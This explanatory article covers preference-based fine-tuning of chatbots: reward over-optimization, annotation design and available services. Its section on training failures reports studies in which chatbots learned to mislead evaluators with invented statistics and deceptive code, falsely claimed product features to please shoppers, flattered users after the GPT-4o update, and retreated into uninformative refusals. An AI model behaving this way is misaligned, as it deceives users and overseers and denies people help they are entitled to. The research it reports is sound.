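All three tests use AI judges. The trained chatbot beat two leading commercial models from the year before on every overall score. Its reward model learned from a public dataset of about 32,000 English comparisons. The chatbot was weakest at data analysis, where it scored 52.5 and GPT-4o scored 57.3. Wang and colleagues think their dataset may have had too few data analysis tasks. The English reward model also tended to favor longer responses, so length may account for part of the gain.

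Chatbots can still lose other skills during this training. In Meta's experiments, online DPO on ordinary user prompts raised the Llama chatbot's Arena-Hard score from 27.8 to 50.4 but cut its accuracy on a mathematics test from 47.4 to 35.0 percent. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on user prompts and mathematics problems together, Arena-Hard rose to 57.1 and accuracy to 57.3 percent. Like OpenAI's use of pretraining data in 2022, this approach keeps training the model on skills that would otherwise decline. Such losses aren't inevitable, though. The models that Bhaskar and colleagues trained only on chat prompts got better at mathematics than they had been after supervised fine-tuning.

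Bhaskar and colleagues also had chatbots reason at length before answering, while the reward model scored only the final response. With GRPO, this raised the average score on three chat tests from 35.8 to 44.0 for a version of the Llama chatbot. For another version, the researchers ranked responses to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and 62 percent of the time they preferred the response from the model that reasoned first. A reward model trained on human preferences can therefore improve how a chatbot plans its answer, even though no annotator ranked the planning.

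## How training on a criterion goes wrong

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, even when the scores are wrong. A fault in a reward model that hardly matters when it ranks only a few responses can therefore spread through a chatbot's behavior once the chatbot trains on its scores.

The exact solution from the previous section gives an idea of how quickly this can happen. Suppose 1 percent of a retailer's chatbot's responses are warm but wrong, like response C. The reward model overrates their warmth and scores them 2 points above all the others, which have equal scores. The best policy would then give such responses this often:

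| Strength of the KL penalty | Factor $e^{2/\beta}$ | Share of warm but wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 1% |
| β = 1 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| β = 0.5 | 54.6 | 35.5% |
| β = 0.2 | about 22,000 | 99.6% |

A test on random pairs of the original responses would hardly reveal the problem, because only about 2 percent of the pairs would include a faulty response.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the general rule. If a share $p$ of the starting chatbot's responses show some behavior, training changes that share by

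$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses with the behavior and $m_0$ is the average over the rest. The behavior spreads whenever $m_1$ is larger. These averages depend heavily on the highest scores, so under strong training a behavior can spread even if the reward model scores it lower on average, as long as a few examples of it score very high.

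### The rise and fall of true quality

Measuring this effect with people would take a great many judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model instead in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of a "gold" reward model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter one, as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They optimized a chatbot against each small reward model with either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

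The small reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting chatbot, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(a - b\,d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that differ between the two methods. By the first formula, quality peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it still held when they went up to 60,000.

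Larger reward models and more data improved the gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. A larger chatbot gained less from the training, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

According to Gao and colleagues, true quality rises less than the score partly because some responses score highly by luck. With ordinary random errors, however, quality would still rise. The researchers attribute its fall mainly to responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model will keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps. In other experiments with InstructGPT, they had seen chatbots write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

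Their gold standard was itself a model, so the experiment leaves out the mistakes that human annotators make. Real training has both problems.

The decline also occurs with DPO and similar methods, which train the chatbot without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality.

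More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They proved, for a simplified model of the problem, that the gain in quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among responses, $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If the gain grows like $\sqrt{\log M}$, doubling the gain means raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

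The measured peaks fitted this pattern closely, and much better than they fitted growth in proportion to $M$. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well. Aouad and colleagues used no human labels and only selected or reweighted existing responses, so the law still needs to be tested by training chatbots and having people judge their responses.

### Low toxicity through refusal

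If a chatbot told the shopper with the blender "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", the reply would get full marks for non-toxicity because it insults nobody. The same reply would get full marks on any other prompt. Huang and colleagues found that models often resort to such uninformative refusals during safety training.

A chatbot trained on safety and helpfulness one after the other became less helpful. At least 97.5 percent of its responses were harmless, but its helpfulness win rate was 34 to 46 percent, below the starting model's 50. Training on both at once gave similar safety without the loss of helpfulness.

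To fix this, they rewrite prompts that test only one goal, starting with those that get mostly unhelpful responses. Another model adds a different kind of request to each prompt. For example, a prompt asking for help breaking into a neighbor's house might also ask what to do when locked out of one's own. Refusing the whole prompt is then no longer a good response, because part of it deserves an answer. They keep versions to which the chatbot gives both acceptable and unacceptable responses, and choose the one with the widest gap in reward between the two. When they trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness in turn, using the rewritten prompts improved results on single criteria by 5 to 12.4 percent and kept the harmless rate above 97 percent. AI models judged the responses, so the scores don't measure what people would think of them.

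### Apparent accuracy through persuasion

Hosking and colleagues found that annotators tend to trust assertive wording. A chatbot trained on annotators' accuracy rankings can therefore earn a higher reward by becoming more convincing instead of more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in training that isn't designed to cause it.

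They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. The rewards came either from a reward model trained on judgments of this task or from one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. Another model of the same size wrote programs and got a reward for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because people who checked such programs in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. New evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program:

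| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong responses approved, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct responses hardly changed. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't trying less hard.

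The trained model's arguments were more consistent than the original model's, and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case it made up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Its faulty programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions, yet often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One faulty program passed only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests. The original model's program passed 58.3 percent, but the evaluators found it easier to fault.

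The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long for most people to read in three minutes, so the setup favored persuasion. But the time limit wasn't unrealistic, since Hosking and colleagues' annotators seem to have worked at least as quickly. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had spotted bad code nearly perfectly when a model was deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing here.

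A follow-up in a shopping setting is closer to what a company might build. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied assistants trained to maximize shoppers' immediate satisfaction. They controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product and recorded how often it claimed that the product had the feature the shopper wanted:

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before training | After training |
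|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, more than 80 percent of the assistant's responses got the top satisfaction rating, far more than before. Its claims had become less dependent on the facts, but its beliefs, which Liang and colleagues measured with multiple-choice questions, had not become much less accurate.

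The estimated harm to shoppers from true but misleading statements also nearly doubled after training. On a broader test covering 100 kinds of assistant, the four types of misleading language that Liang and colleagues tracked each rose by less than 10 percent. The problem seems worst when a false claim pleases the user and the user rates the response before they can check the claim.

### Readability through length and formatting

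A reward model that has learned to associate length with quality can turn a two-sentence answer about a refund into a page of headings and bullet points. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the apparent improvement from PPO came from length alone. They compared the rewards of responses of similar length before and after training, then repeated the training with a reward that measured nothing except closeness to a target length. AI judges compared each trained model's responses with the starting model's:

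| Training data | Average tokens, before and after PPO | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions, human choices | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions, upvotes | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversations, generated preferences | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned ones. Even if the judges favor long responses, that can't fully explain the result. On the web questions, the model trained only on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56 percent of the time, while the longest of eight responses from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48 percent. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

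There is less direct evidence about lists and bold type. People in the PRISM dataset gave somewhat higher ratings to responses with lists and headings, so a reward model trained on such ratings could easily learn to favor them. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tracked qualities including format, conciseness and tone, and found that biases toward particular qualities built up over repeated rounds of training in which a model judged the new responses.

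They reduced the drift by estimating how often each quality had decided a choice in the original data, then instructing the chatbot to keep the same mix in later rounds. Their chatbot's win rate, corrected for length, was 7.66 percent higher than the starting model's and about 2 percent higher than with ordinary repeated DPO. The chatbot also became less biased toward length, although the method wasn't designed for that.

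These datasets record general preferences, not how easily a specified reader can read a response. A reward model trained on preferences from annotators told to penalize padding might have less of this bias.

### Agreement and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models encourage it, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. They generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On about 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average than the corrections.

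One suggested reason is that annotators like responses that seem supportive, and another is that they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters, having one person write the prompts and another rank the responses should help, but nobody has tested this.

OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

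The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of memory, fresher data and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before its release, the update did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the users' response. That response was poor evidence, because people who enjoy flattery will give it a thumbs-up in training and also prefer it in a trial.

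By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

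In its second explanation, on May 2, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before release, offer users an optional early trial, and block a release over behavior problems even when the numbers look good. It called its diagnosis an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change had contributed.

Sycophancy is still a problem. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" changes a model's answer in 4 to 11 percent of cases. One would expect this from training on human approval, but the study couldn't examine the models' internals to confirm the cause.

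### Testing the remedies

**KL limits.** In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score at a given distance from the starting chatbot was the same with or without a KL penalty. The penalty worked like stopping training early, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty, the average answer to web questions fell from 230 tokens to 120. But judges preferred these answers over those from ordinary PPO only 45 percent of the time, hardly better than the starting model's 42 percent. Removing the penalty was also harmful when they trained on conversations with the length-only reward, lowering the win rate over the starting model from 64 to 51 percent.

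The bound from Aouad and colleagues suggests that the KL limit should grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Developers still have to measure quality during training to find where it peaks.

**Fresh comparisons.** Gao and colleagues estimated the effect of covering the same distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Their formula adds $b\,d\log k$ to the final quality, so four rounds would add about $1.39\,b\,d$. The formula assumes that every round works equally well, and they didn't test it. The new judgments also need to be independent of the old bias. Kim and colleagues' results show that repeated rounds can make a bias worse when a model supplies the labels.

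Singhal and colleagues tried to control the length of answers, with mixed results. Rescaling the rewards during training shortened answers to web questions to 128 tokens, and these still won 49 percent of the time against ordinary PPO. On conversations, the same change lowered the win rate to 41 percent. Subtracting a length penalty worked on only one of the three datasets, and on the other two, training failed to raise the reward. Balancing the web comparisons by length removed the reward model's preference for long answers but lowered the model's accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, close to guessing.

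Correcting for length doesn't stop over-optimization in DPO and may make it worse, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. A likely reason is that the chatbot can still learn shortcuts other than length.

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave reward models explicit measures of length, refusal, toxicity and relevance to the prompt. This raised the models' performance at predicting people's choices from below 0.74 to as high as 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They didn't train a chatbot with the improved reward models, so it isn't clear whether those models are harder to exploit.

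For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest deduction that would stop training from increasing it:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

The formula deducts 2 points from the warm but wrong responses at the start of this section, the amount by which the reward model overrated them. Their share would then stay at 1 percent. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested this correction in training, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when it was used to choose the best of several responses. The correction depends on a reliable detector of agreement, which the chatbot could also learn to evade.

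Developers can score each response with several reward models and use the average or the lowest score. A bad response then needs a high score from more than one model. Oprea and Bâra conclude from a review of earlier work that this makes scores more robust but leaves blind spots. If all the reward models learned from annotators who trust confident wording, they will probably all overrate it.

The GPT-4o update shows why developers should test qualities they didn't train for. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had no part in the training and still approved more wrong answers after it, so using new people isn't enough. Checking accuracy requires reference answers, or people with enough time and sources to find the truth. Developers can count how often a chatbot trained on non-toxicity refuses harmless requests. If they trained it on readability, they can track the length of its responses and test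 whether readers can find the answer.

### How much is avoidable

The evidence doesn't show that more training on human judgments always produces more deception, even if people reward only what looks good to them. When Shapira and colleagues chose the best-scoring of many responses, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, but fell on the majority, where it scored correction higher. Selecting for high scores can therefore improve accuracy where the scores are right. They could predict the direction from the scores beforehand, so a developer can check for this problem before training. The reinforcement-trained chatbot they tested was still more sycophantic overall than its supervised fine-tuned version, so a minority of bad scores can outweigh the rest.

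Wen and colleagues' control experiment also suggests that the scores are the main problem. When they used the same training method but rewarded actual correctness, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. This is encouraging for questions with checkable answers, such as whether a refund limit matches the retailer's policy. It helps less with medical advice or a long legal argument, where an expert may need hours to find out whether a response is correct.

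## How a company builds ranked data for its own voice

A retailer needs people to judge whether a response sounds like the retailer, because it can't look that up the way it can look up a refund limit. Those people need to know what to look for, and the style guide that many companies already have for their staff is a reasonable place to start.

### From style guide to criteria

Suppose the style guide of the blender retailer asks for a voice that is "friendly but professional". Two annotators could agree with this and still rank the same responses in opposite orders, because one finds "Hey there!" friendly and the other finds it unprofessional. Mercor's *Writing great instructions*, a vendor's advice to companies that buy annotation, suggests dividing style into parts such as formality, humor and enthusiasm, and giving good and bad examples of each. The retailer's version might look like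 this:

| Style guide | What annotators check | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Speaks to the shopper as "you" | "You can return it until May 30." | "Customers may return it until May 30." |
| Friendly | Apologizes once for a problem | "I'm sorry it arrived cracked. We'll send a new one." | "I'm so, so sorry it arrived cracked! We feel terrible! We'll send a new one." |
| Professional | Uses no slang or jokes | "Your refund should arrive in five days." | "Your cash should land in five days, woohoo!" |
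| Professional | Answers in the first sentence | "Yes, we deliver on Sundays for $5." | "Thank you for asking about Sundays. Yes, we deliver then for $5." |

Each bad example should give the same facts as the good one, so that an annotator can see that the fault is in the style. In Mercor's sample guide, however, the good answer about managing stress recommends exercise, meditation and better use of time, while the bad one tells the reader to "just chill out". The bad answer is too casual, but it also contains hardly any advice. Under the heading for clear language, the good and bad examples are identical.

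The guide should also cover exceptions. A cheerful tone suits a question about gift wrapping but not a report that a blender has cut someone's hand.

Annotators will find cases that nobody expected, so Mercor recommends logging their questions in a shared spreadsheet, numbering each version of the instructions and recording which version applied to each judgment. The retailer can then find judgments that no longer hold after a change in its style or its facts. If it extends its refund limit from 30 days to 60, response C in the blender example becomes correct and response A becomes wrong.

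Including the current policy in every prompt is safer still, so that the chatbot learns to state, in the company's voice, whatever policy it has been given. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) advises against using supervised fine-tuning to add entirely new knowledge and recommends document retrieval instead.

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave, which Mercor calls a best-in-class style guide. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, including honesty and care, and retired much of the detailed style guidance. It explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. A company using a strong model may likewise need fewer rules for the chatbot, but it still needs detailed rules for its annotators, who have to make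 the same choice when they see the same pair of responses.

### Prompts from real customers

The best prompts are real customer questions, including the misspelled and angry ones. Most questions in a random sample will be routine, so the retailer should add more of the difficult kind, such as complaints, safety problems and requests it has to refuse, where the right tone is hardest to find.

Before using the questions, the retailer should check that its terms with customers allow it and remove anything that could identify a person. Software can find card numbers and email addresses, but a person has to look for details like "I run the only bakery in the village". It is better to replace names and order numbers with invented ones than with tags, because a chatbot trained on many responses that begin "Dear [NAME]" may start to write "Dear [NAME]" itself.

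### Pairs that differ only in style

Training on a preference pair makes the chatbot more likely to write like the preferred response in every way, including ways the annotator never considered. Random differences tend to cancel out over many pairs, but the chatbot can learn any that are consistent.

In the blender example, A and B are both correct, so preferring A to B teaches the chatbot to avoid legal language. The retailer could teach C's warmth without its wrong refund limit by correcting the facts first: "I'm sorry the blender didn't suit you. You bought it two days ago, well inside our 30-day limit, so we can refund it."

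One way to produce such pairs is:

1. For each prompt, someone who knows the policy lists the facts that a correct response must contain.
2. The chatbot writes several responses under different style instructions.
3. The same person checks each response against the list and corrects or discards any that fail.
4. Annotators rank the remaining responses by style alone.
5. Software compares the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses. If the preferred ones are nearly always longer, the retailer adds pairs in which the shorter response is better.

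Like the accuracy threshold described earlier, the third step puts accuracy ahead of tone, so annotators never have to decide whether a charming tone makes up for an error such as a wrong refund limit.

The rejected responses should show faults the chatbot actually has. Together AI, which offers DPO as a hosted service, suggests pairing a specific failure with the behavior the company wants instead. A polite but stiff chatbot won't learn much from pairs in which the rejected response is rude, because it rarely writes rude responses. Google's *Gemini Tuning updates* recommends removing pairs without a clear gap in quality between the two responses. For voice, the two responses should differ clearly in style but state the same facts.

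Lambert warns of prefix bias, in which the beginning of a response influences people's choices too much. If every friendly response begins with a warm greeting, annotators may reward the greeting and barely notice the rest. The retailer can test for this by giving both responses in some pairs the same first sentence and checking whether the preferences change.

### Who ranks the responses, and what it costs

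The retailer's support staff know its policies and its voice, but they may not notice jargon that they use every day. Customers can tell whether a response is clear and pleasant, but usually not whether it is correct. It makes sense for staff to check the facts and for customers, or people like them, to rank the tone. A vendor's annotators can judge many more pairs, but they know neither the company nor its customers, so they become useful once the ranking instructions work.

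Thumbs-up ratings from live conversations are much cheaper, but they can reward flattery, as the GPT-4o update showed. Having someone other than the prompt's writer choose between the responses might reduce this, but Lambert points out that it makes long conversations hard to collect, because the person chatting has to wait for that choice before continuing.

Data vendors are expensive. Lambert's example of a smaller contract is about \$500,000 over six weeks. The buyer usually has to discard more of the early batches, when the two sides are still settling what they want. The goal is for the data to visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week.

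Buying human data from a vendor doesn't always work. A team doing it for the first time may not have its training and testing software ready, so it can't tell the vendor what to change. It then has to spend the last weeks collecting comparisons of responses from a model it doesn't trust. Vendors also favor large customers and famous names, and Lambert says some have delivered what they owed only after a customer threatened legal or financial action. The standard terms often forbid the buyer to publish what it makes from the data. Lambert thinks few organizations have the time and expertise to make full use of the data they buy.

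A company that only wants to change its chatbot's tone should therefore try a small project with its own staff first. Annotators in the text-spans study described earlier took about seven minutes to compare two long responses. At that rate, collecting three judgments on each of 1,000 pairs would take 350 hours, or almost nine weeks of one person's work. Customer-service responses are shorter, so comparing them would probably take less time.

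Recommendations on the number of pairs differ widely. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* suggests at least 100 to 500 examples, while OpenAI says DPO generally needs thousands to tens of thousands. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* recommends starting with 50 carefully written examples for supervised fine-tuning and building up to hundreds or thousands. It also warns that training on a large amount of internal data can make a model worse if the company doesn't select the best examples first. This applies especially to old support transcripts, which include staff's poor replies as well as their good ones.

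### A test set

The retailer should set some prompts aside for testing before anyone writes training pairs, and keep all of a customer's questions in the same set. It should also hold out a few whole topics, to see whether the voice carries over to topics the chatbot hasn't trained on.

The test should compare the trained chatbot with the original one given good written instructions, because the training has to improve on what those instructions achieve. People who did none of the training rankings should judge the responses without knowing which version wrote them. Someone should check the facts in the responses separately.

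A small test may not show which version is better. If people prefer the new version on 60 percent of 50 prompts, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so the two versions could easily be equally good. With 400 prompts, the margin is about 5 points.

### The Good Vibes Corp demonstration

OpenAI published a worked example of this kind of project in June 2025, in which an invented company, Good Vibes Corp, wants its support chatbot to be energetic, very friendly and enthusiastic. OpenAI chose DPO because there is no objectively correct way to answer in such a voice.

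The data was entirely synthetic. OpenAI began with ten customer questions, such as when an order will arrive and how to claim on a warranty, and had GPT-4.1 mini write 49 related questions for each, making 500 in all. The same model then answered every question twice. OpenAI told it to write the preferred response as an "outrageously friendly" support agent for Good Vibes Corp, and to make the rejected one terse and factual, with no empathy or politeness.

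OpenAI used 400 of the pairs for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing. It trained GPT-4.1 mini for two passes through the training data in batches of eight, or 100 updates. It set β to 0.1, near the bottom of the 0 to 2 range its service allows, so that the preferences could change the model's style considerably.

A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored responses to the test prompts from 0 to 4. A score of 2 meant pleasant but not obviously enthusiastic, 3 meant energetic and friendly, and 4 required several upbeat phrases, emojis or exclamations, along with empathy and proactive help. The average rose from 2.525 before training to 2.975 afterward, just below the score for energetic and friendly.

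OpenAI's example shows that a few hundred pairs of responses can noticeably change a model's tone, and the published code makes the method easy to copy. But it is weak evidence about ranked data, because no person ranked the responses. OpenAI assumed that the friendly one was always better. OpenAI says the data only illustrates the method and that a real project should collect or select high-quality preferences.

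The test was also narrower than its 50 prompts suggest. The code doesn't shuffle the questions before dividing them, so 49 of the 50 test prompts come from a single original question, which asks about faster shipping. The model had trained on that question but on none of its variations. The result suggests that the tone carried over from questions about warranties and discounts to questions about shipping speed, but it is weak evidence of how the model would answer an angry customer with a broken product. Also, 50 whole-number scores can't average 2.525, so either the judge gave fractions of a point or the average covers fewer responses.

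The pairs differ in much more than tone. In OpenAI's sample, the friendly response has 48 words and several emojis, and lets the customer give either an order number or an email address. The blunt one has seven words and asks only for the order number. A model trained on such pairs could learn to write longer responses, use emojis or offer more help, and the judge might reward any of these.

The most important comparison OpenAI left out is with prompting. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the outrageously friendly responses before OpenAI trained it, so it could already write that way when asked. In the test, the original and trained versions were both told only "You are a customer-support assistant." One more sentence in the prompt might have raised the score at least as much as the training did. OpenAI also skipped the supervised fine-tuning it recommends before DPO, so a full project might do better.

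### A broadcaster's principles: ABC Align

*ABC Align* (Seneque, Ho and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, the country's public broadcaster, tried to build the broadcaster's standards into language models. The team considered training a model from scratch, as the financial company Bloomberg had done, but decided that it would be too expensive and would soon be out of date. Because labeling even a small set of data would take editorial staff a lot of work, the team used people's judgments sparingly.

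GPT-4 Turbo read news articles and wrote a difficult question and a reasoned answer based on each. It then rewrote every answer twice, once to fit the ABC's published AI principles better and once to go against them. Each time, it also received two human-reviewed questions and answers from an internal ABC tool. This produced 897 pairs.

Seneque and colleagues used the data to train two small open-weight models, which are models that anyone can download and change. They began with supervised fine-tuning and continued with ORPO, a method similar to DPO that needs no reference model. For comparison, they trained the same models on 897 random pairs from UltraFeedback, the general dataset that GPT-4 had labeled. These are the changes in score compared with the original pretrained models, as a percentage of the original score:

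| Model | Preference data | Science reasoning (ARC) | Social bias (BBQ) | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | ABC | +6.4% | +7.5% | +23.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | UltraFeedback | +2.8% | +7.6% | +21.8% |
| Mistral 7B | ABC | +2.7% | +5.3% | +18.0% |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | −0.9% | +5.3% | +12.3% |

The ABC's data helped more with reasoning on both models and with truthfulness on Mistral. The choice of data made no real difference to bias, and the gains in truthfulness on Llama were nearly the same. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on preferences of any kind rather than from the broadcaster's principles. Meta's own chat version of Llama 3, trained on more than 10 million human-annotated examples, did much better on bias than the ABC's version but slightly worse on truthfulness.

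Before any further training, both models also predicted the principled answers more easily than the unprincipled ones. Seneque and colleagues suggest that, in their original training, the models may already have learned some of what the ABC wanted.

The principles were also hard to use as criteria. One is that staff will be accountable for content made with AI, and another is that the ABC will respect creators' rights. These are commitments about how an organization behaves, so an annotator can't check them by reading a response. The team had to use public tests as substitutes, with TruthfulQA for accuracy and BBQ for bias. They didn't measure whether responses sounded like the ABC or met its editorial standards, and left ABC-specific tests for future work.

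Seneque and colleagues also tried instructions without training. With the AI principles in its prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's bias score rose by 77.5 percent compared with a prompt that only called it a helpful assistant. But the prompts lowered scores on TruthfulQA by up to 5.6 percent. They warn against comparing these figures with the training results, because the models and test formats differed.

Supervised fine-tuning took 2.4 hours and ORPO took 3.8 hours, on a single graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. For a project of this size, nearly all the effort goes into deciding what the organization wants and collecting data that represents it.

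### Choosing a method

There are four main ways to give a chatbot a voice:

| Method | What the company provides | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Instructions and a few examples | Trying out a voice or changing it quickly | The instructions add to the cost of every request |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Good responses | A consistent tone or format | The data has no examples of what to avoid |
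| DPO | Preference pairs | Fine distinctions that are easier to recognize than describe | The chatbot also learns any other consistent difference |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts and a way to score responses | Qualities that a program or judge can score reliably | The chatbot can exploit faults in the scoring |

Companies that sell fine-tuning services disagree about which method to use for tone. Microsoft recommends starting with supervised fine-tuning for most projects, including style projects. OpenAI lists tone as a use for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but considers supervised fine-tuning a poor fit for tasks where quality is subjective. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* suggests reinforcement learning for creative writing, provided the company can design a good reward. None of them provides measurements comparing the methods on a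 company's voice.

When Microsoft added DPO for GPT-4.1, AliciaFrame (2025) wrote in *June Fine-Tuning Updates* that the method is as effective as RLHF. Meta's experiments with Llama don't support that claim for general chat, but DPO may be enough for a modest change, such as adopting a company's voice.

Prompting should come first because it is quick and shows whether the criteria make sense. Microsoft argues that fine-tuning can use more examples than fit in a prompt. This advantage has shrunk because the Gemini 4 models accept about a million tokens, and all 500 Good Vibes pairs would take up roughly a tenth of that. Fine-tuning can still save money by making prompts shorter, but starting with Gemini 3, Google Cloud charges 1.5 times the normal price to use a tuned model. At that price, fine-tuning saves money only if the instructions it replaces made up more than a third of the cost of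 each request.

If prompting isn't enough, the usual next step is supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, followed by DPO on the pairs. Google Cloud strongly recommends this order and says one or two passes of supervised fine-tuning are usually enough. Together AI considers supervised fine-tuning most useful when the company's data is very different from what the model has seen before.

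The value of β also needs testing. OpenAI suggests starting around 1, while Google Cloud recommends staying between 0.01 and 0.5. A lower value lets the model change more, but at exactly zero it learns nothing.

Reinforcement learning with a rubric makes sense when the company can write down nearly everything it wants and has a judge that applies the rubric well. The Good Vibes scale would be risky to train on because it gives the top score for multiple emojis and exclamations, and the chatbot would probably learn to put them in every response.

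### What companies can use in December 2026

OpenAI is closing the service it used for its demonstration. Since May 7, 2026, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start, according to OpenAI. On July 2 it also stopped new training for customers who hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027.

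Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI lists January 14, 2027 as the retirement date for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, so a company that trained GPT-4.1 mini on the last permitted day could use the fine-tuned model for about a week. The evaluation tools from the demonstration were due to shut down on November 30, 2026.

Other companies still offer all three kinds of training, though usually not on their newest models:

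| Company | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 models, including 3.8 Flash | Gemini models, including 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite, in preview |
| Amazon | Open-weight models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and some open-weight models | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | o4-mini, and GPT-5 with approval |

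Google expanded its service most recently. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list full support for supervised fine-tuning of several Gemini 3 models from October 19, 2026, and of Gemini 3.8 Flash from November 20. Google's *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI* names two older models for DPO, which Google calls preference tuning, while the sample code in the current instructions uses Gemini 3.5 Flash.

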